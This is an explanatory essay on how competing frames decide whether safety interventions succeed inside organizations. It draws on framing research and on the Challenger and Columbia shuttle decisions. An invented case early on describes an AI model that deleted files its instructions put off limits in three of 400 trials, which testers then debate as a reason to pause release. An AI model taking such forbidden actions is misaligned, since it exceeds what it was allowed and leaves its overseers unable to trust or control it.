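# How competing accounts decide whether safety interventions succeed inside organizations

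## What a framing contest is and how it is fought

A safety intervention is an act inside an organization meant to prevent harm by stopping, delaying, withholding or removing something or someone. Some interventions remove a leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, staff and outsiders immediately disagreed about whether safety had anything to do with it. Other interventions pause work, such as training an AI system or preparing for a launch, while somebody investigates a suspected fault. A company may also decide not to release a finished product.

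People see the drawbacks of a safety intervention immediately, but they cannot observe the harm it prevents. Colleagues who have to obey, defend or pay for the intervention must therefore interpret it before deciding whether to support it. It might be a precaution, a panic, a grab for power or a bid for publicity, and the facts alone often fit several of these.

A frame is the interpretation a person uses to decide what is happening in an unclear situation. A framing contest is a struggle between people with different frames, each trying to get the organization to act on theirs. Both ideas owe much to research on protest movements. In *Framing Contests* (2008), the management scholar Sarah Kaplan applied them to companies by studying a communications firm that had to decide what to invest in after its market collapsed. Her model follows such contests step by step, although the study did not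 involve safety interventions.

### Why the evidence seldom settles it

Suppose a tester at an AI company runs a new model through 400 trial tasks and finds that in three of them it deleted files that its instructions had put off limits. One colleague blames a badly built test that could be fixed in an afternoon. Another thinks the failures are early signs of a habit that will show up more often once customers give the model longer tasks. They agree on the count, and more trials might not settle their disagreement. If the next 400 produce two deletions, the first colleague can point to a falling rate and the second to a fault that persisted despite the attempt to fix it.

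Disputes about danger are often hard to settle with evidence. The harm is usually rare or has never happened, so people argue from small samples and from tests that may not resemble real use. A successful intervention also prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. If a company withholds a dangerous product, the product injures nobody, and people who doubted the danger have no new reason to change their minds.

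*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of research on how activists win support, uses the term "empirical credibility" for the fit between a frame and events in the world. A frame has empirical credibility when an audience can read those events as signs of the problem the speaker describes, whether or not the speaker's claim is true. The review's most extreme example is Heaven's Gate, a sect whose members killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft was following a comet. The comet was real, and a few people took it as proof of that belief.

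A safety dispute differs in one respect, because a cracked pipe will burst whatever the staff believe about it. Until it bursts, their beliefs determine whether the line keeps running. Benford and Snow took their examples from social movements, so applying the idea to a factory or laboratory is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

### Frames, diagnoses and remedies

The concept of a frame comes mainly from the sociologist Erving Goffman, whose *Frame Analysis* (1974) examined how people organize and make sense of experience. For example, when a fire bell rings in an office, someone who thinks there is a fire heads for the stairs, while someone who thinks it is the monthly drill finishes an email first. In Goffman's terms, the interpretation that turns a meaningless noise into an alarm is a primary framework. The drill is a keying, because everyone goes through the motions of an evacuation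 and knows that they mean something else. A fabrication is a scene staged to mislead others, as when a thief sets off the same bell to empty the building. Staff who hear that their company has withheld a product for safety's sake can likewise interpret the decision in several ways, including as a show staged to mislead people.

Unlike an individual, a group has to arrive at a frame by talking, and Benford and Snow stress that collective frames are more than a sum of private opinions. The parts they identify in building one include a diagnostic frame, which is an account of what the problem is and who or what is to blame for it, and a prognostic frame, which is an account of what should be done. In the invented case, the statement that the model tends to override its instructions is a diagnosis, and the proposal to hold the release until somebody understands why is a prognosis.

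People who agree on a danger can still fight over its cause and its remedy. American nuclear disarmament groups in the 1980s all feared the weapons but quarrelled bitterly over the cause of the threat. Their explanations ranged from runaway technology to the defense industry to a general decline in morality. The movement against the death penalty split over the remedy, with one wing pressing for abolition and the other trying to save clients one at a time.

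Diagnosis also tends to narrow the choice of remedy, according to some of the research that Benford and Snow review. Colleagues who trace a danger to a reckless executive see dismissal as reasonable and a software patch as irrelevant, while those who trace it to a faulty component see the dismissal as a pretext. So people who argue about whether an intervention was excessive often disagree about the diagnosis, and they may not notice.

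The claimant, the person or body asserting that there is a danger, also has to give people a reason to act. Benford and Snow call this motivational framing. Benford studied the disarmament movement and found that when activists stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was, they weakened their own sense that anything they did would help. They got around this problem by talking about duty. A claimant inside a company who describes a catastrophe a few months off could likewise weaken colleagues' sense that they can help.

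Resonance is the degree to which a frame fits what its audience already believes, values or wants. If the tester shows the deleted files to engineers who lost a week's work to a similar fault last spring, they will probably listen. A sales team with a launch event scheduled will find the same evidence harder to accept. Benford and Snow trace resonance to credibility and salience. Credibility depends on the evidence, on whether the speakers' conduct matches their words, and on who the speakers are. Peace groups, for example, liked to have former members of the defense establishment, such as Daniel Ellsberg, speak for them. Salience depends on how central the values in question are to the audience, and on how well the frame matches their daily experience and the stories they tell about themselves.

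Benford and Snow complain that studies of framing contests mostly state or imply that the winners had the most resonant frame. This explanation is circular if winning is the only evidence of resonance, so researchers need to find out what the audience believes before anyone knows the result. Benford and Snow also report a study by Valocchi of the civil rights movement, in which the successful frame owed its place to funding, favor with political elites and the repression of rivals.

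Better evidence for framing comes from Cress and Snow, who compared 15 organizations of homeless people in eight American cities, looking at organization, tactics, politics and framing together. A well-developed diagnosis or prognosis was the condition most persistently present where the groups got results. This does not prove that the frames caused the results, but the study examined framing alongside rival explanations, which Benford and Snow found almost nobody else had done.

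### What makes an act legitimate

A frame can resonate and still fail because people deny that the body behind it has the right to decide. Legitimacy is the shared judgment that an act, or the body that took it, is proper and should be accepted. A restaurant owner may think a health inspector's closure order is mistaken and still obey it, because he accepts that inspectors have the authority to close kitchens.

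Suchman (1995) distinguished three forms of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy*, the article from which most later work on the subject starts. In the restaurant case, the closure order has pragmatic legitimacy for diners who don't want to fall ill. It has moral legitimacy for people who think it wrong to serve food from a dirty kitchen. It has cognitive legitimacy because closure orders are so familiar that everyone understands what they are and hardly anyone thinks to question them.

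Suchman's definition of legitimacy covered actions that people see as "desirable, proper, or appropriate". *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later chapter that he co-wrote, drops "desirable" to keep legitimacy separate from reputation and status. The change suits safety interventions, since few people desire a shutdown. The chapter also sorts organizations into four states. Most are accepted, which means that nobody has thought about their legitimacy lately. Some are proper, which means that somebody examined them and approved. The rest are debated or illegitimate. An accepted organization is more secure than a proper one because nobody is checking it. The debated state tends not to last, because people strongly prefer a plain yes or no.

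Deephouse and colleagues illustrate acceptance with the 1960s saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM. Any other purchase needed an explicit defense. Planned work inside a company has much the same advantage, because people have to justify stopping it but not carrying on with it.

The organizational researcher Leigh Tost distinguishes a person's own view that something is proper from the group's collective judgment. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, 2026) describes a growing body of research on how the two combine. The distinction helps explain why an engineer who privately thinks a pause is foolish may go along with it as long as everyone else appears to, then object as soon as she learns that they share her doubts.

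People who make a decision usually try to legitimize it with an account, an explanation to those affected of why they made it. In an early study by Elsbach, accounts that acknowledged failings worked better than accounts that denied responsibility. Ashforth and Gibbs (1990) warn in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* that an organization that works too hard for approval risks "protesting too much" and seeming manipulative. A claimant who keeps adding justifications for a shutdown may therefore strengthen suspicions of another motive.

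### The CommCorp study

Sarah Kaplan spent eight months observing how managers at a company she calls CommCorp made strategy from day to day. The telecommunications industry had just crashed, and nobody could say with confidence whether demand would come back. She followed six decisions across two projects. Managers fought over five of them, and two of those fights ended with the decision deferred.

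Each manager had a view of where the market was going (a diagnosis) and of what kind of project suited it (a prognosis). When managers' views matched, they could make a decision without a contest. When their views clashed, managers tried to get the company to adopt their own, and *Framing Contests* reports that those most skilled at this shaped the frame that prevailed. The warning about tautology applies here too, because skill is hard to measure apart from success. The study partly avoids this problem because an observer on the spot could record managers' moves as they happened instead of reconstructing them from the result.

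The contests usually began with managers arguing over data. When the data didn't settle the matter, they argued over whether the people presenting it, whom Sarah Kaplan calls "claimsmakers", were entitled to speak. This shift makes sense because when two forecasts rest on different assumptions and no one can test either, listeners have little to go on except the forecaster's standing. The contest also gets personal at this stage, because listeners hardly treat figures as evidence when they come from someone who has lost the argument over standing.

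Frame realignment eventually produced the decision, when there was one. Somebody changed a frame so that people who had opposed or ignored it could support it.

One firm's project, known as Last Mile, became the subject of a framing contest. The name is a telecommunications term for the final stretch of line between the network and the customer. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, the firm's research laboratory wanted a comprehensive expansion of high-capacity fiber optics to reach more consumers and drive sales, while others at the company believed that the market for fiber had dried up.

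Supporters made their case in a 119-page slide deck. As the argument over the facts went on, the deck doubled to 238 pages, but the two sides were still at a stalemate, and the project's leader eventually walked out. The added pages did not resolve the dispute because a forecast of demand in a market that has just collapsed depends on assumptions about the collapse. A reader who rejects those assumptions has no reason to be persuaded by another hundred pages based on them.

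CommCorp eventually approved a smaller project, once its backers presented it as support for one of the company's business units. The people who had resisted a bold bet on fiber could accept modest help for an existing part of the firm.

The project's description and size both changed at that point. A cheaper project is easier to approve under any description, so the episode doesn't show how much the new frame helped by itself. The failure of the longer deck is easier to interpret. It is discouraging for anyone who hopes to win a safety argument with one more round of testing, although a test can sometimes settle what a market forecast cannot.

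### Four kinds of realignment

In a piece for the Rotman School of Management, Sarah Kaplan writes that realignment aims either to neutralize the opposition or to win it over, and she compares it to what social movements do. Researchers who study those movements had already sorted the methods into four types, which Benford and Snow describe with examples.

Bridging links people whose frames already agree but who have had no connection. West German campaigners against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund used it to join forces with peace, ecology and women's groups. The tester in the invented case might discover that the security team has worried for months about software with too much access to customers' machines. Bridging is presumably the easiest of the four because nobody has to change their mind. Benford and Snow suspect that it is among the most common, though they found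 little systematic research on it.

Amplifying means emphasizing a value the audience already holds. If staff pride themselves on never having lost a customer's data, the tester talks about that and leaves the theory of machine behavior for later. People can use this method whatever the merits of their case. The review's examples include white separatists who recast their cause as love, pride and "heritage preservation".

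Last Mile comes closest to extending, which means widening a frame to include concerns that matter to the audience but that the original left out. The business unit's needs became part of the argument for fiber. But several movements that tried extending their frames fell into disputes over purity and turf, and members of the nineteenth-century American labor movement stretched theirs until their own leaders found it unpalatable. Support won this way can also be shallow. A sales director who backs a delay because it gives her time to fix the price list may stop backing it when the list is ready.

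Transforming replaces an old understanding with a new one. Benford and Snow found few studies of it. They single out one about a Black feminist collective that used FBI statistics and social science to try to overturn myths about rape. The equivalent in a company would be a workforce that comes to see a late launch as a mark of competence instead of a failure. A claimant is unlikely to bring about that change in the week before a release.

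Realignment involves compromise, which is a bigger problem for safety proposals than for investment proposals. Last Mile's supporters accepted less than they had asked for, but a small fiber project was still worth something to them. A pause that covers only the work its opponents can spare may prevent nothing. If the tester asks for a delay and wins agreement to a warning label instead, she has realigned successfully but may still not have prevented the harm.

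### Frames and interests

Sarah Kaplan argues that under real uncertainty, frames shape what people take their interests to be. A skeptic could object that frames are only decoration, because laboratories want funding, business units want to protect their budgets, and managers know what they want before they find the words for it.

Someone who runs a business unit at a firm like CommCorp cannot choose a frame by consulting her interests, because she needs a frame to tell what her interests are. A big fiber project could rescue her division if demand is about to recover, but it will use up money the division needs if the crash is permanent. An employee with shares in an AI company is in a similar position when somebody proposes delaying a product. The delay costs her money if the product is safe but may save her a good deal if the product is about to cause a public disaster.

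*Framing Contests* treats frames as part of the political process that produces a decision, not only as a way to justify what powerful people have already decided. It also argues that uncertainty lets new people gain power, and that contesting a frame is one way to do so. This is meant as a middle position, in which frames limit what managers can see but managers also use them deliberately.

The argument's logic holds wherever people's stakes depend on a disputed fact. The evidence is harder to judge, because the skeptic would also predict that a research laboratory favors more research spending. Stronger evidence would be a manager who argued against her own budget, or who switched sides after accepting a new diagnosis while her pay and position stayed the same. Money and formal authority remain serious rival explanations of who wins.

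### What happens when nobody wins

At CommCorp, when managers could not resolve a framing contest, the decision was deferred. Deferring a proposal to invest means that the company keeps its money and the project does not start, so the opponents get what they wanted, at least for the time being, without having persuaded anyone.

The advantage shifts to the other side when a claimant wants to halt work already under way, because the work continues while the decision is deferred. Her opponents can prolong the argument without having to show that the work is safe, and honest doubt prolongs it as well as obstruction does. The tester's first colleague, who blames a badly built test, can postpone the halt just by asking for better data.

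What deferral does therefore depends on what the organization will do if nobody decides anything.

| Question under dispute | What happens while the dispute goes on |
|---|---|
| Start a new project | The project waits |
| Pause work already under way | The work continues |
| Withhold a product with a fixed release date | The product goes out on the date |
| Withhold a product that needs a signature first | The product waits |
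| Dismiss a leader | The leader stays in charge |
| Reverse a dismissal that has already taken effect | The leader stays out, at least formally |

The two rows about products describe the same wish to withhold but opposite results, and the only difference is a rule about signatures. Such rules assign the burden of proof, which is the often unspoken rule about which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. An organization can also try to settle the matter in advance with a threshold commitment, a rule that a named finding will trigger a named response, such as a pause. This would remove the benefit of stalling if everyone agreed on when the finding had occurred. Otherwise, the two sides argue about that instead.

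The last row also needs a qualification. A board that dismisses a leader acts before the contest begins, so a stalemate should favor the board. But staff can make an exit threat, a credible statement that they will leave unless the organization changes its decision. Delay then hurts the board more each day, so the formal position is a poor guide to who is ahead.

Events can also change a safety dispute while the decision is deferred. Benford and Snow describe how frames and events shape each other. In their example, public argument over abolitionism in Cincinnati before the Civil War helped cause riots, which then changed the terms of the argument. In a safety dispute, an accident during the delay can end the argument in the claimant's favor, but too late to be of use. A quiet month helps her opponents, who can cite it even if it was likely whichever side's diagnosis was right.

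Knowledge at Wharton took CommCorp as a lesson that managers facing uncertainty should resist a quick bottom-line analysis and might do better to encourage employees to champion rival frames. That sounds right for an investment that can wait a quarter. But if the disputed work continues during the debate, a longer debate means more exposure to whatever worries the claimant. To avoid that exposure, a manager who follows the advice would have to suspend the work first, and whether to suspend it is what the debate is about.

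The model rests on one firm and six decisions, too few to show how often a contest ends in deferral. *When Shared Frames Become Contested* (Altmann, 2016) offers some support from elsewhere. It found that managers of different functions who had shared a frame began to contest it once they disagreed about how to assemble new capabilities. This suggests that a company's agreement on safety in principle could break down in a similar way when somebody has to carry it out. But this study, too, examined how firms adapt to changing conditions and included no safety decision. CommCorp's managers were risking money on a market and could expect to see whether it recovered. A person who wants to stop something dangerous may have only days to make her case, and if she succeeds, she may never find out whether she was right.

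## Who has to prove what: the Challenger and Columbia shuttle decisions

Someone deciding whether to halt dangerous work can start from a simple rule, which is to stop when the probability of a disaster, p, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L, is greater than the cost of the halt, C. Dividing both sides of p × L > C by L gives a threshold for the probability, p > C/L.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that postponing a rocket launch costs $1 million a day and that losing the rocket and its crew would cost $3 billion, so far as any sum can stand for lives. The threshold for a one-day delay is then a 1 in 3,000 chance of disaster. An engineer who puts the chance at 1 in 100 and a colleague who puts it at 1 in 1,000 should both want to wait, so they have no reason to argue about the launch even though their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

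A delay usually reduces a danger without removing it, so the fair comparison is between the risk now and the risk later. If waiting for better weather would cut the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 1 percent, the wait is worth 4 percent of $3 billion, or $120 million.

Now suppose the manager in charge will postpone the launch only if somebody shows that the rocket has at least a 95 percent chance of failing. She is acting as if one day's delay cost $2.85 billion. She would never defend that figure, but nobody asks her to, because a demand for proof sounds rigorous and the figure is never stated. She would go ahead even if an engineer convinced her that the launch had a 20 percent chance of killing the crew.

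Requiring proof that nothing will go wrong before a launch also has a drawback, because no rocket would leave the ground. The burden of proof has to fall either on those who want to launch or on those who want to delay.

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On 27 January 1986, NASA called off the launch of the space shuttle Challenger because of high crosswinds and rescheduled it for the next morning. Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time. The forecast alarmed engineers in Utah at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters.

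The engineers were worried about the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. When a booster ignited, pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rubber had a fraction of a second to close the gap before hot gas got through. Each joint had a second ring, but since 1982 NASA had listed the joint as a part with no backup, because the bending could keep the second ring from sealing. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared the effect to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack.

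Most of what outsiders know about that evening comes from testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986). In a first call at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol staff suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon to launch. Judson Lovingood, a manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, thought the company wanted a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, also on the call, thought they were raising questions for the right people to look into. Lovingood proposed warning more senior officials of a possible delay, but Reinartz decided against it.

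By the second call, at 8:45 p.m., Thiokol was asking for a delay of more than a few hours. Robert Lund, its vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985. That flight had frightened the engineers because hot gas had blown past a primary ring and turned the grease behind it black.

The Marshall managers attacked the reasoning. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind a ring, so temperature did not seem to separate good flights from bad ones. Others asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he knew only that colder was "away from goodness". George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed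 the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without such a rule. By his own account, he said something like they might not launch until April if they followed it.

The remark about April brought a much longer delay into the calculation. Waiting until the afternoon would delay the launch by a few hours, whereas a standing temperature rule could delay it by months. On the invented figures, a 90-day delay would cost $90 million and raise the threshold for postponing from 1 in 3,000 to 3 in 100. Boisjoly's inability to give a number then begins to matter, since a reasonable listener might wonder whether the risk was as high as 3 percent. So Mulloy had a point, but the participants could have postponed for a day while they argued about the rule. They didn't have to choose between launching at 26°F and adopting it permanently.

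At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, testified to the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed them to reassess because it did not consider the recommendation acceptable. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol had asked for the break on its own initiative.

The discussion was meant to take five minutes but lasted thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the case again. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers and stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly then tried with photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision. He asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend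 a launch. They had some technical grounds. In tests, O-rings had still sealed with large pieces cut out of them, and the managers believed that the second ring would hold if the first did not. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room ever spoke in favor of launching.

When the company came back on the line at 11 p.m., Joe Kilminster, its booster program manager, read a statement saying that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

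The data were inconclusive throughout, but Thiokol treated that as a reason to wait at 8:45 and as a reason to launch two hours later. Lund explained the change to the Commission by saying that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that its motors were ready to fly, but that night the company found itself trying to show that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

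Nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail in the cold. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of them worked the next day, in the launch that killed the crew, so such a proof would have been false.

Still, Hardy had promised not to overrule the contractor, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by standing by its recommendation against it. The engineers' own managers gave up that veto, and the Commission concluded that they did so at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Mason disagreed, testifying that Hardy's comment had made little difference to him.

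The same switch of roles happened the next morning over ice that had formed on the launch tower overnight. Rockwell, which built the crew-carrying orbiter, feared that pieces of ice would strike it. Its representative told the 9 a.m. meeting that the company could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Rockwell's president of space transportation had meant this as a recommendation against launching, but Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, said afterward that it hadn't sounded like one of the company's usual objections. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous but also criticized NASA for seeming to require a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. This case is the better test of NASA's habit of demanding such proof because the ice played no part in the accident, so the Commission's criticism can't be attributed to hindsight about a disaster caused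 by ice.

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

### What the charts left out

Thiokol's charts covered the history of O-ring damage, and the people on the call compared the temperatures of the flights with damage. Those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The group did not look at the flights without damage, which were all warm. The Rogers Commission included those flights in the following count.

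| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights, out of 24, included all four of the coldest. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because it relies on a cutoff between warm and cold chosen after seeing the results. But the Rogers Commission printed the two plots one above the other, and readers can see the difference without statistics.

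Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, fitted a logistic regression to the records of 23 launches before the Challenger accident. This method estimates how the probability of an event (here, damage to an O-ring) changes with some other quantity (here, temperature). They then estimated the chance that damage would lead to a catastrophic failure of a joint. The estimated probability of such a failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, the temperature at which Challenger launched, and about 2 percent at 60°F.

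In the invented accounts above, cutting the risk from 13 percent to 2 percent is worth 11 percent of $3 billion, or $330 million, enough to pay for nearly a year of delay at $1 million a day. Even Mulloy's wait until April would cost far less than that. A wait for 60°F would probably have been much shorter, because two days before the teleconference the forecast was for the mid-sixties.

The 13 percent estimate is somewhat doubtful. No shuttle had launched below 53°F, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve holding for another 22 degrees, and only four flights had launched in the cold. Getting from a scorched O-ring to a lost shuttle takes further assumptions. But the decision doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a day's delay would have been worth it even if the true probability had been a hundredth of the estimate.

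Dalal and colleagues also knew which part had failed, which nobody on the prelaunch call could have known. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, badly affects accident inquiries because investigators trace a single chain of causes back from the wreckage. Before the launch, the O-rings were one of many parts whose failure could kill the crew. If managers had delayed a launch every time a contractor raised a concern, the shuttle might never have flown.

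Both sides had credible evidence about whether the O-rings would seal in the cold. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, although in a test rig rather than an actual joint. Thiokol's bench tests from the spring of 1985 suggested that cold made the rings slower to seal. Engineers squeezed a ring between metal plates, then moved the plates apart as a joint would open, to see whether the rubber stayed in contact. It did at 100°F, but at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when they ended the test after ten minutes. Thiokol had sent these results to Marshall in August 1985.

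Although the people on the call could not have known that Challenger would be lost, they could have known that every cold flight had suffered damage and that the behavior of the rubber explained it. A table like the one above takes a few minutes to draw up, but nobody did it. This was partly the engineers' failure, since they had been collecting the evidence for a year. But the managers were asking for proof that the seal would fail, and the engineers spent the evening looking for that proof when a comparison of risks would have been enough.

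If the 13 percent failure estimate is right, Challenger would have flown safely about seven times in eight. After a safe flight, people would have concluded that Thiokol's engineers had been wrong, the lowest temperature in the flight record would have dropped from 53°F to 31°F, and Boisjoly would have had a harder time arguing against a cold launch the next winter.

### Did managers knowingly trade safety for the schedule?

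According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. Having known and having had reason to know are different charges. A manager who knew and launched anyway put the schedule ahead of the crew's lives, while one who didn't know but should have made a mistake, though perhaps an inexcusable one.

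In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on years of work with the same documents, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the first charge. She attributed the launch to what she called the normalization of deviance, in which people in an organization come to accept, by small steps, a condition that their own standards once ruled out. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, so nobody feels that they are deciding to take a large risk. In her account, the managers broke no rules on the night of the teleconference. They held the engineers' argument to Marshall's usual standard of quantitative evidence, judged that it fell short, and dealt with it at the level where such problems belonged.

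Much of the evidence that the Rogers Commission collected fits this. The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found a ring eroded by 0.053 inches. Flights continued while managers worked out how much erosion a ring could survive. At one stage they predicted a worst case of 0.090 inches and were reassured by evidence that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches gone, a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests raised that limit to 0.125 inches, and the margin looked large again. After the flight at 53°F, Thiokol described the condition as "not desirable but is acceptable".

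The engineers contributed to this. Boisjoly opened his case on 27 January with an unaltered chart from an earlier presentation in Washington, where it had helped to explain why the shuttle could keep flying. That must have made it harder to use the chart as a reason to stop the launch.

Vaughan's claim that people followed the rules is less convincing once the years before the launch are included. In July 1985, after discovering that a primary ring had never sealed and that gas had eroded the second one, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. This formal notice barred flight until somebody resolved the problem or gave a good reason to fly anyway, which put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to launch. Mulloy then waived the constraint himself for six flights in a row before Challenger's. NASA required such constraints to be reported to the next level of management, but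 the officials there had not heard of this one. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, recommended closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system while his company was still trying to solve it. He told the Commission's chairman that he did so "because I was asked to do it."

The argument that managers knowingly traded away safety rests on warnings they had undoubtedly received. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failure in one of these joints would mean loss of life. That October, another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!" The night before the launch, McDonald told Mulloy that he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the decision to a board of inquiry.

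But the managers who received warnings may not have believed them. The charge requires someone who thought the crew stood a serious chance of dying and approved the launch anyway. The people who left evidence of that belief were trying to prevent the launch. Lund comes closest to an exception, because he recommended against launching and then reversed himself within a few hours, but he testified that his earlier worry was about "the unknown". William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that he would have objected had he known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight, but this is weak evidence because he had every reason to say so afterward.

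On this evidence, the drift Vaughan described better explains why the danger seemed small. The schedule probably mattered too, without anyone having to act in bad faith. Someone who would never accept a 13 percent chance of killing seven people may still direct all the hard questions at those who want to wait when a launch is due in the morning.

### How the warning stayed below the people who decided

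The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument. NASA divided shuttle management into numbered levels, with the booster project at Level III and the people who approved launches at Levels II and I. At about 11:30 p.m., just after the teleconference, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the program at Level II. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings.

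Mulloy defended this on procedural grounds. He said the parachutes came up because the weather in the recovery area was outside a written launch criterion. No criterion covered joint temperature, so the O-rings were a Level III matter that Level III had resolved. At 5 a.m. he told Lucas much the same, and Lucas, who was outside the launch decision chain, passed nothing on.

A few hours later, an inspection crew used an infrared thermometer on the boosters and read about 25°F on the left one and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The crew's supervisor, Charles Stevenson, confirmed to the Rogers Commission that his team had no temperature limits for the boosters. Under the rules, a reading without a limit was not a problem, so the crew did not report the readings, even though the previous night's argument had been about temperature.

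### How falling foam became a maintenance matter

Seventeen years later the shuttle Columbia was lost after a piece of insulating foam broke off its external fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to regard such strikes as routine. Parts of the orbiter's heat shielding were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them, and the original specification did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the vehicle. Columbia's first flight, in 1981, nevertheless damaged more than 300 tiles. Tanks continued to shed foam, but shuttles kept landing, with an average of 143 dents in the tiles per flight.

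Engineers and managers gradually changed how they described foam strikes. They began to call a strike "in-family", NASA's term for a problem that people had seen before, analyzed and understood. They had seen foam strikes before, but they did not understand why the foam came off, and attempts to fix it had failed. They also began to call the damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long technicians would need to prepare the orbiter for its next flight.

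The most important label was "In-Flight Anomaly." When NASA applied it to an event, somebody had to resolve the problem or show that it was no threat before the next launch. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off a fitting near the front of the tank, called the bipod ramp, and dented one of the boosters. Every previous loss from that spot that NASA knew of had counted as an In-Flight Anomaly. This time the program's control board rejected a recommendation to use that label and instead assigned an "action," a request to find the cause by a certain date. The date then slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. The change of label moved the burden of proof, because an action did not hold up the next launch as an anomaly would have.

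Managers approved the first of those flights based on two slides containing the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed and the claim that foam loss had never caused serious damage. The safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the foam would stay on. The Board called this calculation sleight of hand because it left out three known losses, and put the true rate of loss at about one flight in ten. Officials at the review did insist on changing the description of foam from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". This change acknowledged the danger, but the shuttle could fly under either description.

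NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and by December 2002 the schedule had no spare days left. Linda Ham, who would chair the management team for Columbia's flight, sat through the review of the two slides without challenging them. During that flight she looked at them again and wrote to her superior, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". As the Board read it, she was worried that a weak rationale might delay the next launch, and was not asking whether it meant Columbia was in trouble.

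The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had read the earlier Challenger inquiry when it wrote *Report Volume I* (2003). A later chapter, *History As Cause*, applies Vaughan's phrase "the normalization of deviance" to both accidents. The phrase fits Columbia better, because deviations were gradually accepted over more than twenty years and nobody at the decisive review argued for stopping.

### Three requests for a photograph

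Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and the foam hit the wing about 82 seconds later. Engineers found the strike on film the next day but could not see where the foam had landed or what it had done, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Turning the shuttle for the photographs would have briefly interrupted some science experiments but nothing else, and the images would have shown whether there was a problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's reconstruction, the engineers asked for the photographs in three ways.

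| Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the group that studied the launch film, on 17 January | Wayne Hale, a shuttle program manager | Hale asked a military contact on 22 January to start planning |
| Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, on 21 January | Lambert Austin, a NASA engineering manager | Austin telephoned the military but said he was only gathering information |
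| Rodney Rocha, for the team of engineers assessing the damage, on 21 January | Paul Shack, a manager in his own engineering department | Shack replied the next day that the program was not requesting images |

On the morning of 22 January, Ham learned that people had asked the military for images without her permission. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the images. None did, and none knew who did. She did not ask the engineers who were assessing the damage. NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it, and a liaison officer later wrote to the military asking for help ensuring that future requests came through official channels.

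The assessment team heard that the answer was no and thought it was a reply to their own request, though it was only partly that. They also heard that they would get pictures only for a "mandatory need". When the Board later asked what that meant, most of them shrugged. They thought the need was obvious, but they had to show that the damage was dangerous to get the pictures, and they couldn't show that without them. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch would fail, and Columbia's engineers had to meet much the same standard just to find out whether anything was wrong.

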